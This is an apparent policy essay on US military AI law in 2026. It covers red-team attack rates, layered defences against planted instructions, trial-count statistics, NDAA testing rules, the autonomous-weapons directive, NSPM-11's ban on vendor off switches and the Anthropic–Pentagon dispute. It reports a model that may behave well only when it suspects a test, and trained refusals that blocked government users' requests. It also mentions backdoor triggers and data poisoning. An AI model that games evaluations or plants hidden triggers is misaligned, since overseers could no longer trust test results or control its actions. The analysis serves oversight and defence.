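Congress could set a legal limit, for example that attacks on any military AI agent must succeed less than 1% of the time. But the measured success rate depends on the attacker. Some recent models would meet this limit against the attacks from Gray Swan's contests and could fail it against the automated attacker that Kurakin and colleagues built. The rate also depends on how attacks are scored. *INFUSE*'s average was 19.6% with an AI judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

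Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a big collection of attacks can consist mostly of one attack repeated, so a large test is not necessarily a good one. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A supplier facing a fixed legal test would have a strong incentive to train its model on that test.

The law could require image classifiers to have a certified radius, a guarantee that holds against every attack within that radius, including ones not yet invented. But with the 2019 method, a system would have been both correct and certified at a radius of 1.0 on only 37% of pictures, and the guarantee still would not have covered an attack such as painting a roof.

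A better argument for a legal standard is that it need not guarantee invulnerability. American testers rate burglary-resistant safes by how long they withstand an expert with specified tools, often 15 or 30 minutes. A standard could similarly require an AI system to withstand an attacker with a stated level of access, skill, time and computing power. DARPA's aim of raising an attacker's "computational and economic cost" fits this approach.

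Such a test can measure differences between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that contestants broke every model but had far more success with some than with others. An attacker needs 200 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.5%, and about 12 at 8.5%. If each attempt also had a 2% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the attacker would succeed before detection about 20% of the time against the stronger model and 81% against the weaker one.

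Layers of defence make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a model resists 95% of planted instructions, a filter catches 90% of those that get past the model, and limits on the agent's permissions block 80% of the harmful actions that remain. One attack in 1,000 then does damage. If the enemy learns to evade the filter completely, the figure rises to one in 100, which is still better than the one in 20 that the model would allow alone. But the layers have to fail for different reasons, and two filters built on the same language model may miss the same attacks. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

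Unlike a burglar, who has to work on the real safe while a guard may be on the way, an enemy can often practise unobserved on a copy of a commercial or open model. CAISI also reports that attacks which succeed against robust models are particularly likely to work on weaker ones. Once an enemy has found a reliable attack, repeating it takes almost no effort, and all 200 attempts may have happened before the defenders could notice any of them. A test of how much effort an attack takes should therefore assume that the enemy has practised.

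The cost of a successful attack will also fall as attackers get better tools. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills. A system that withstood an attack with a given budget in 2025 might not withstand one with the same budget now. A workable law would set the testing method and let the testing body update the attacker, perhaps every six months, as DARPA plans to do with its research challenges.

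It would also limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. This limit is easier to write into law because it doesn't depend on predicting the enemy's skill. Testers can give the agent hostile instructions, assume it obeys, and check whether it can reach a secret file or a weapon's release system. If it can, an attack success rate of 0.5% is probably too high.

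## Testing and security rules before and after deployment

The defence policy law for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write its own tests and security rules for military AI, with deadlines from April 2026 to January 2028. Congress has not set a maximum failure rate or a minimum resistance to attack. President Trump added orders in NSPM-11, most of them due sooner. Someone still has to decide which systems must pass which tests, and who can refuse to approve a system that fails.

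### Which systems the department must assess

Section 1533 is the broadest of the law's testing provisions. The department had until 1 June 2026 to form a team from several of its offices, led by the chief digital and AI officer. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework must cover performance, documentation, testing procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The department must then assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

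The depth of an assessment will depend on how a unit plans to use the model. This makes sense because the same model might draft leave requests in one office and rank targets in another. Congress called the deciding factor "ultimate use case-based risk" but did not define it. The team will have to decide, for example, whether to assess a tool that summarises intelligence for a target list as it would a weapon or as it would a tool that drafts leave requests.

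A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Systems that are still in research or testing don't count. In a hypothetical department, a chatbot used by 600 clerks would be a major system, but a targeting tool used by 40 officers would not. If each clerk asks the chatbot ten questions a day, 1% of its answers are bad, and each bad answer wastes five minutes, the department loses five hours of work a day. If each officer asks the targeting tool for five recommendations a day, and one recommendation in 1,000 is a civilian building, the tool recommends a civilian building about once every five days.

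The number of users is easy to count and gives a fair indication of how often errors will occur, but not of how much harm each error will do. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that the law doesn't make clear how the department will assess them. Congress could solve most of this problem by also covering every system that supports the use of force, however few people use it.

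Section 6603 similarly requires the intelligence agencies to write policies for testing AI in classified settings. The Congressional Research Service lists nine qualities that the tests should evaluate, including safety, transparency and lawfulness. These standards are for common uses of AI, so an unusual and dangerous use could fall outside them too.

### Security before and after purchase

Section 1512 required the department to put a security policy for all its AI into effect by 16 June 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists seven threats: prompt injection, tampering, data leaks, attacks through suppliers, malicious code hidden in the file that stores a model, copying a model by questioning it many times, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. The list omits poisoned training data, which is odd because 250 poisoned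 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The department can add it, however, because the list is open-ended.

The policy must cover a system's whole life and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress also wanted a report by 31 August 2026 on whether the department's existing security practices work. The report had to cover AI software that staff use without permission, which no approval process can catch.

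Section 1513 requires the department to write security standards for suppliers, with advice from industry and universities, that address disloyal insiders, poisoned data and tampering. It must then make the standards binding on contractors who develop, store or host AI, by changing its purchasing regulations or by similar means. It has to weigh the security benefits against how much the standards would slow development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, judging by Hegseth's strategy memo of January. They list only one date for this section, a status update due to Congress on 16 June 2026.

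In NSPM-11, the White House gave two tasks to the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks. By 3 October 2026, they had to write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for every national security agency and submit standard methods for test and evaluation, the formal checks that a system must pass before and during use. The President's advisers review both documents first, and the agencies will publish the methods only "where appropriate". Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy or a supplier to prepare for a test, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding the test's flaws.

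The test methods were due eight months before the section 1533 team must finish its framework. If the team adopts them, suppliers will face one set of tests. But NSPM-11 does not mention the team, and a supplier could have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same model.

Section 1534 created a task force to spread AI sandboxes through the department, for beginners as well as experts. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where people can try AI tools without affecting real operations. For example, a supply officer could ask an agent to reroute 50 convoys and see what it did, without any real trucks moving. Basumallik and colleagues praise the attention to training but point out that Congress did not address how a successful experiment moves from the sandbox into use.

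| Deadline | Duty | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Form the sandbox task force | Section 1534 |
| 1 June 2026 | Form the assessment team | Section 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Put the AI security policy into effect | Section 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on contractor security | Section 1513 |
| 1 August 2026 | Brief Congress on sandboxes | Section 1534 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on current security practices | Section 1512 |
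| 3 September 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October 2026 | Submit security baselines and test methods | NSPM-11 |
| 1 January 2027 | Name leads for specialised areas | Section 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | Section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major systems | Section 1533 |

Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the first eight deadlines the department met, because Congress asked for briefings and reports to its own committees, and a briefing may leave no public document. The committees are better placed to know. Under section 1533, the department must brief them within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the creation of the team, so they should have known by early July whether the team existed.

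### How many trials a safety claim needs

Congress did not specify how much testing is enough, and for rare failures the amount is very large. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures look for the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

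The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is an upper bound, so the true failure rate may be far lower. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The last column of the table shows how long these trials would take in the field at ten a day.

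| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

Simulation is much quicker. At ten minutes a trial, 20 simulators running day and night would finish 30,000 trials in less than 11 days, but the results are only as reliable as the simulators. If one trial failed, testers would need about 47,400 in total to support the same claim. Testers have to set their stopping rule in advance, because the 95% figure no longer holds if they extend the test whenever they get an unfavourable result.

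Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the use. If each of GenAI.mil's roughly 500,000 near-daily users made one request a day, there would be about 50 failures a day. At the same rate, a ship's defence system that engaged ten targets a year would fail about once in 1,000 years. An evaluator with good evidence from an earlier version or from tests of the parts may need fewer trials, but has to justify assuming that the evidence still applies.

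### Why a clean test can mislead

The trials in a large test are often not fully independent. Testers might reach 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the system always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario, they have only 300 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100.

The rule of three also assumes that the mix of conditions in the field will be the same as in the test. A weakness that shows up once in 100,000 ordinary missions has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30,000 trials, yet an enemy can exploit it every time, as with the paint pattern on the launcher roofs. Testers therefore need people who deliberately search for such weaknesses, and they should report those results separately from the average failure rate.

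Test evidence applies only to the version that was tested, so updates cause a different problem. One shortcut is to give the old and new versions the same inputs and count disagreements. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so its failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the old version passed all 30,000 trials, and the two versions then agree on 3,000 fresh inputs. With 95% confidence in each bound, the old version's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and the disagreement rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The bound for the new version is the sum of the two, which is 11 times weaker than the old bound. It holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%, because either bound could be wrong. A supplier that updates its model every month would quickly lose the benefit of a long test.

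Some models also suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. Only 4% of 30,000 trials, or 1,200, would then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400.

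The Institute's figure does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. It also omits how often the model suspects a test during real work, which is the comparison a military buyer most needs. If the rate is just as high there, the suspicion cannot help the model tell tests from real work. Testers could measure this by mixing replayed records of real missions with artificial scenarios and comparing the model's behaviour in each. They would also want records of failures in service, because those failures happened under real operating conditions.

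### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets the strictest approval process for military AI. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it publicly in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless one of several exemptions applies, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve such a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

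The 2023 directive already requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. After a software change, testers must also repeat earlier tests to check that the safety features still work. The directive does not set a failure rate or a number of trials.

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot, although many readers think it does. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

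The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Section 1061 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. The notice must be unclassified, explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. Congress had already required annual reports on approvals until 2029 and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The waiver notice can still arrive after the weapon has been used. The department also does not have to report when a waiver outlasts its expected term, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require this.

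NSPM-11 requires an update to the directive by 3 September 2026 and a review every year. The President wanted the new version to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Either a stricter or a looser rule on human judgement could fit that wording. It is unclear whether Hegseth issued the update on time or what it changed. If he issued it on time, the committees should have been briefed by early October, but the department does not have to brief them in public. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the rules.

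Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a gap and favours updating the existing definitions. The definition matters most for software that recommends targets. If an officer approves each recommendation, the software is not an autonomous weapon under the directive and does not need the senior review. But an officer who approves 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds for each one, which may be enough to confirm a ship on the open sea but is hardly enough to check who is inside a building.

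### The House and Senate proposals for 2027

Both chambers of Congress sought to change these rules in the defence policy law for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, shows the House's approach. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text the Senate committee approved in June.

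| Subject | House subcommittee, May | Senate committee, June |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The Secretary writes rules on human involvement within a year | The directive's standard becomes law, with "ultimate human responsibility" for force |
| Fail-safes | Rules for intervention and override that are realistic in combat | Ways to intervene, stop the system and return to manual control |
| Decision records | "Appropriate" rules on auditing and tracing | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
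| Incidents | A reporting programme with protection for people who report | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Testing | In proportion to the risk of the mission | Realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt |

The House draft would extend the policy to more kinds of system, adding AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including software for planning and choosing targets. The directive is weakest on these systems. But the draft leaves most of the content to the Secretary, who would report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032. The version that Basumallik and colleagues discuss is firmer and includes procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force.

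The Senate committee went into more detail, listing required features and so giving a fuller account of "appropriate" judgement than the directive ever has. An operator must be able to supervise the weapon, receive enough data to do so, and intervene or end the engagement. Much of the testing language repeats the 2023 directive, but the Secretary could no longer drop it without asking Congress. The committee also included a ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

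The Senate text also urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI, so it was not an attempt to keep the technology out of weapons. It drew mostly on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The text also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly's aim was to keep people in charge of lethal force.

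The House subcommittee had the more developed plan for incidents, which would include unintended harm, actions outside approved limits, serious loss of performance in realistic use, and near misses. Staff and contractors would report incidents to one official, and would be protected from punishment if they acted in good faith. The official would decide whether each incident needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. A department-wide response would require a written plan and proof that any fixes were in place before anyone used the system again. Congress would receive yearly totals and trends, with an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031.

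Protecting people who report matters because a unit that loses its favourite tool after each report will soon stop reporting. The House draft's requirement for "prompt" reporting is weak because it sets no deadline. A separate bill by Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand would set reporting deadlines of 72 hours and seven days, which would let Congress tell when a report is late. But three days is seldom long enough to trace a failure that developed over hundreds of steps, so early reports would often have to describe the event without its cause.

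Another House section aims to speed up deployment by creating a framework for putting AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. At ten minutes a trial, 30,000 trials take about 208 days on one simulator, so testers would need seven simulators running continuously to finish within 30 days. That doesn't include time for attackers to test the system or for repeating trials after an update. Few office tools need that much evidence, and the framework would have to comply with existing testing rules. But the department would report to Congress each year on its progress towards the 30-day target and would not have to make a similar report on the faults its testers found or missed.

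The negotiated text that the House of Representatives released on 8 December keeps several testing measures. One creates a national list of test sites and allows regional test hubs, an idea from the House subcommittee's draft. Others concern an alternative testing route for certain acquisition programmes, test corridors for small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a pilot programme for tools that protect the data in AI systems.

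It is less clear how much of the rules on human judgement, fail-safes and incident records survived. None of them has its own heading in the bill's procurement and research titles, but they may be in a later title on cyberspace, where the House subcommittee had put its versions. Until the law is in force, the department's duties on all three come from the existing directive and whatever update the Secretary has made to it.

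### How much to leave to the department

The deadlines in section 1533 seem slow for this technology. The framework is due almost 18 months after the law took effect, and the first full set of assessments is due more than two years after that same date. If a supplier replaced its model every four months, it would be on its seventh version by the time those assessments were due. Basumallik and colleagues see a risk that the team will fall behind, but they note that Congress sometimes gives agencies deadlines they cannot meet. They also think Congress should have said more about what "governance structures" and risk levels must include.

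There are good reasons to leave some terms open. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, where a crew may have seconds to react, needs a different level of human judgement from a drone hunting people in a city. A single legal limit on failure rates could be too strict for one and far too loose for the other. It could also block a system that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would assist.

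"Appropriate" has been the standard since 2012 without a clear definition, so nobody outside the department can easily show that a weapon breaches it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust safeguards in the 2027 law itself. The Senate committee's list of features is a reasonable middle course. Testers can determine whether an operator can stop a weapon, and the answer doesn't depend on which model runs inside it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them.

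Flexible standards also need independent bodies to apply them. The main one is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered a cut that roughly halved its staff, saying much of its work was redundant. The department's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If the number of AI systems it had to examine also doubled, it would have one-sixth as much money for each.

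The services run their own tests, and some of the central office's work may well have duplicated them. But the services want their programmes to succeed, and an outside tester is useful mainly when a popular system fails. The Senate committee's text would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt, which is probably the most expensive kind of testing. Congress has protected part of the capacity for this testing through section 1507 of the 2026 law, which bars the department from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a formal certification. The negotiated bill for 2027 also has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Neither measure replaces the lost funding, which Congress would have to restore in the appropriations act.

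## Who may alter or switch off a model the military uses

Tests can show whether an operator can stop an AI system, but not whether the company that built it should also be able to. The word "control" is used for both issues. AI safety researchers mostly use it to mean that people can correct or halt a system. In procurement debates, it usually means that the state, not the vendor, decides how the military uses a system.

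A system can satisfy one meaning and fail the other. If a supplier can halt a faulty drone by remote command, people can stop the drone, but the supplier could also ground it in the middle of a battle. If the drone instead runs entirely on military computers and its operators' stop button doesn't work, no company can interfere, but nobody can stop the drone.

One paragraph of the White House's NSPM-11, the assurance pillar, requires AI systems to be controllable and also restricts what companies can do to a system that personnel depend on for their missions.

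### The ban on outside off switches

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, sums up the demand as no "kill switches" in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, where he and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays.

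A company breaks this rule if it has an off switch, even one it would never use. Compliance therefore depends on where the model runs. If soldiers send their questions to the vendor's data centre, the vendor can always cut them off. If the department keeps a copy on separate servers, the vendor can't, but the cloud company running those servers, also a commercial entity, presumably could turn them off. The White House lets agencies meet the duty through "contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a company to use an off switch, but it doesn't remove the switch and has no effect on an adversary.

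The grammar also leaves unclear whether the words about government approval apply only to modification or to disabling and degrading as well. On the first reading, a company could not hold an off switch even if the department wanted it to. Nguyen adopts the second, which makes more sense because a commander might want the vendor to be able to shut down a hijacked agent on request.

### Ending contracts, and the exceptions

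Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors. The White House did not define a pattern, though a single refusal would not seem to qualify. The policies include all four pillars, so a company could lose its contracts for building ideological bias into a model as well as for keeping an off switch.

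An agency can end a contract for default, which means it holds the supplier at fault and may charge the supplier the extra cost of a replacement. The agency can also end a contract for convenience, in which case it normally pays for the work already done.

Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year when they need the company for national security, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the President's advisers within 30 days, but they don't have to tell Congress. The memorandum does not rule out a second waiver when the first expires. A company whose model the military cannot replace could stay under waiver for years, so the threat of termination is weakest against the suppliers the military depends on most.

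### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

Nguyen argues that the ban on off switches can only be understood in light of the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. The fullest public account of that dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin draws on both sides' emails and declarations.

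US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see how the department used the model.

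In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

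The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The department and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about current plans than about who should set the limits. But Parnell's statement did not fully address Anthropic's concern about weapons, because under Directive 3000.09 a person can be involved by deploying a weapon that then selects its own targets.

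On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

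In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

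Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page justification that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

In May 2026 the department made agreements with eight other companies. Under Hegseth's January order, any AI services covered by these agreements should be open to every lawful use. With more suppliers, the department loses less if one withdraws. Nguyen sees the same purpose in NSPM-11's order to bring in models from multiple vendors.

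### Why two courts disagreed

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers more broadly to "any person".

Lin blocked the President's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed this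 harm against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August, Lin decided for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) summarises the majority's reasons in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

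| Question | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, the government had no basis to expect sabotage | Yes, the department had "ample support" |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated for public criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
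| What happened to the designation? | Lin set it aside under section 3252 | It stands under the 2018 law |

The judges disagreed partly because the laws at issue differed, but they also looked at different ways a vendor can influence a model. Judge Lin emphasised what Anthropic could do after delivery. The company cannot access, change or shut down a deployed copy of Claude Gov, and the government stopped arguing that it could. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

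The appeals judges emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The California record contains an example from 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

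A company that cannot switch a model off can still train it to refuse some requests. If a trained refusal counts as a capability to "prevent use" under NSPM-11, suppliers may have to remove every refusal that could hinder a mission. An agency could avoid this by testing the model to find out what it refuses and approving it with those refusals in place, since the government would then know about the refusals and control the decision to accept them.

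The government also worried that a future model might contain a harmful change that its tests would miss. The concern is reasonable, because the detectors in the TrojAI contests could miss a hidden behaviour with an unreliable trigger. But it applies to all the department's suppliers, including the eight companies that made agreements in May.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. Until it does, the exclusion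 under the 2018 law remains in force, while Lin's judgment lifts the wider ban.

### When a vendor finds a dangerous flaw

Suppose a military logistics unit uses a vendor's model to schedule 200 deliveries a day. The vendor's researchers discover that a phrase in a shipping document makes the model send the delivery to the wrong depot. The phrase appears by chance in the documents for one delivery in 1,000, or about once every five days, but an enemy who learned it could plant it in many documents.

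The vendor may not know which units use the model. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts to Claude Gov, and its role ends once it has provided the model to the department or a main contractor. A warning might have to pass through a contractor and a programme office before it reached the logistics unit. NSPM-11 neither requires vendors to report flaws nor names an official to receive the reports. The White House defined "AI incident response" in the memorandum, but the term appears nowhere else in the published text. It may appear in the classified annex, which was due by 3 September.

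The government decides what happens next, because the vendor needs its approval to change the model. The memorandum doesn't specify whether that approval should come from a contracting officer, a security official or a commander. Whoever decides will need to learn from the vendor how serious the flaw is and how easily someone else could find it, and from the department what it would lose without the model. If staff working by hand could schedule only 120 deliveries on time, withdrawing the model would delay 80 a day to prevent one misdirected delivery every five days. That would be a bad trade unless an enemy was likely to learn the phrase.

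Repairs are slow in any case because, according to Lin's order, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department then test. The times in the table are all invented, including the 30 days for training and 14 days for military testing.

| Arrangement | Flawed model stopped after | Replacement in service after |
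|---|---|---|
| The vendor can act alone | 2 hours | 30 days, without military tests |
| The government must approve, but nobody knows who decides | 5 days | 49 days |
| The government must approve, with a duty officer and a backup model ready | 6 hours | 44 days |

The need for approval delays the shutdown by almost five days if nobody knows who decides, but by only four hours if there is a duty officer. An enemy who knew the phrase could misdirect up to 1,000 deliveries in five days. The clause affects the repair less, because training and testing take most of the time. The department could use another supplier's model as the backup, which is a practical benefit of the May agreements.

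Requiring approval for updates can also prevent accidental harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. An update to a military model could cause a similar failure during an operation, even if the vendor meant well.

Under US civil aviation rules, an aircraft manufacturer must report certain defects within 24 hours of identifying them, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to ground the aircraft. A military AI contract could set a similar deadline for the supplier to warn of defects. It could also let any unit stop using a model immediately, but require a central office to approve the replacement.

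Vendors will give such warnings only if they feel safe doing so. Part of Michael's case against Anthropic was that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. A cautious lawyer at another company might now advise staff not to ask such questions. The House subcommittee's proposal to protect contractors who report incidents in good faith would help, provided it covered flaws that have not yet caused an incident.

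### Wartime authority and the vendor's knowledge

The government's best argument is that an army cannot base its plans on a tool that someone else may withhold. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but sees "operational uncertainty" when the company reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If this is accurate, the department was right to reject the arrangement, because a crew facing an incoming missile has no time to call a supplier.

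Another reason to give the government the final decision is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company. The appeals judges wrote that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic did not dispute the government's authority over military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company's refusal to sell a product for a certain use doesn't stop the government from buying a different one.

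Vendors know things about their models that a buyer may not. Amodei told the department in January that the proposed limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Tests could show whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets, and the developer's evidence should count heavily. An AI company has no special authority on whether the government should analyse Americans' data on a vast scale, which is mainly a legal and political question.

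The military also loses some safeguards when it excludes the vendor. The commercial version of Claude has monitors that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This arrangement protects military secrets but leaves the department to notice misuse and attacks by itself.

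The evidence on whether the dispute will deter companies from defence work is mixed. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers raised concerns with it about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. CCIA, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But all these sources have an interest in the outcome, and eight companies still made agreements in May.

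The government could reduce this fear while giving up little. Lin noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a threat. The termination order in NSPM-11 is a more ordinary tool than the designation, although an agency that counted public criticism as part of a "pattern of conduct" would invite the same free speech claim. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official and the other essayist, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

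### Whether Congress should draw the line

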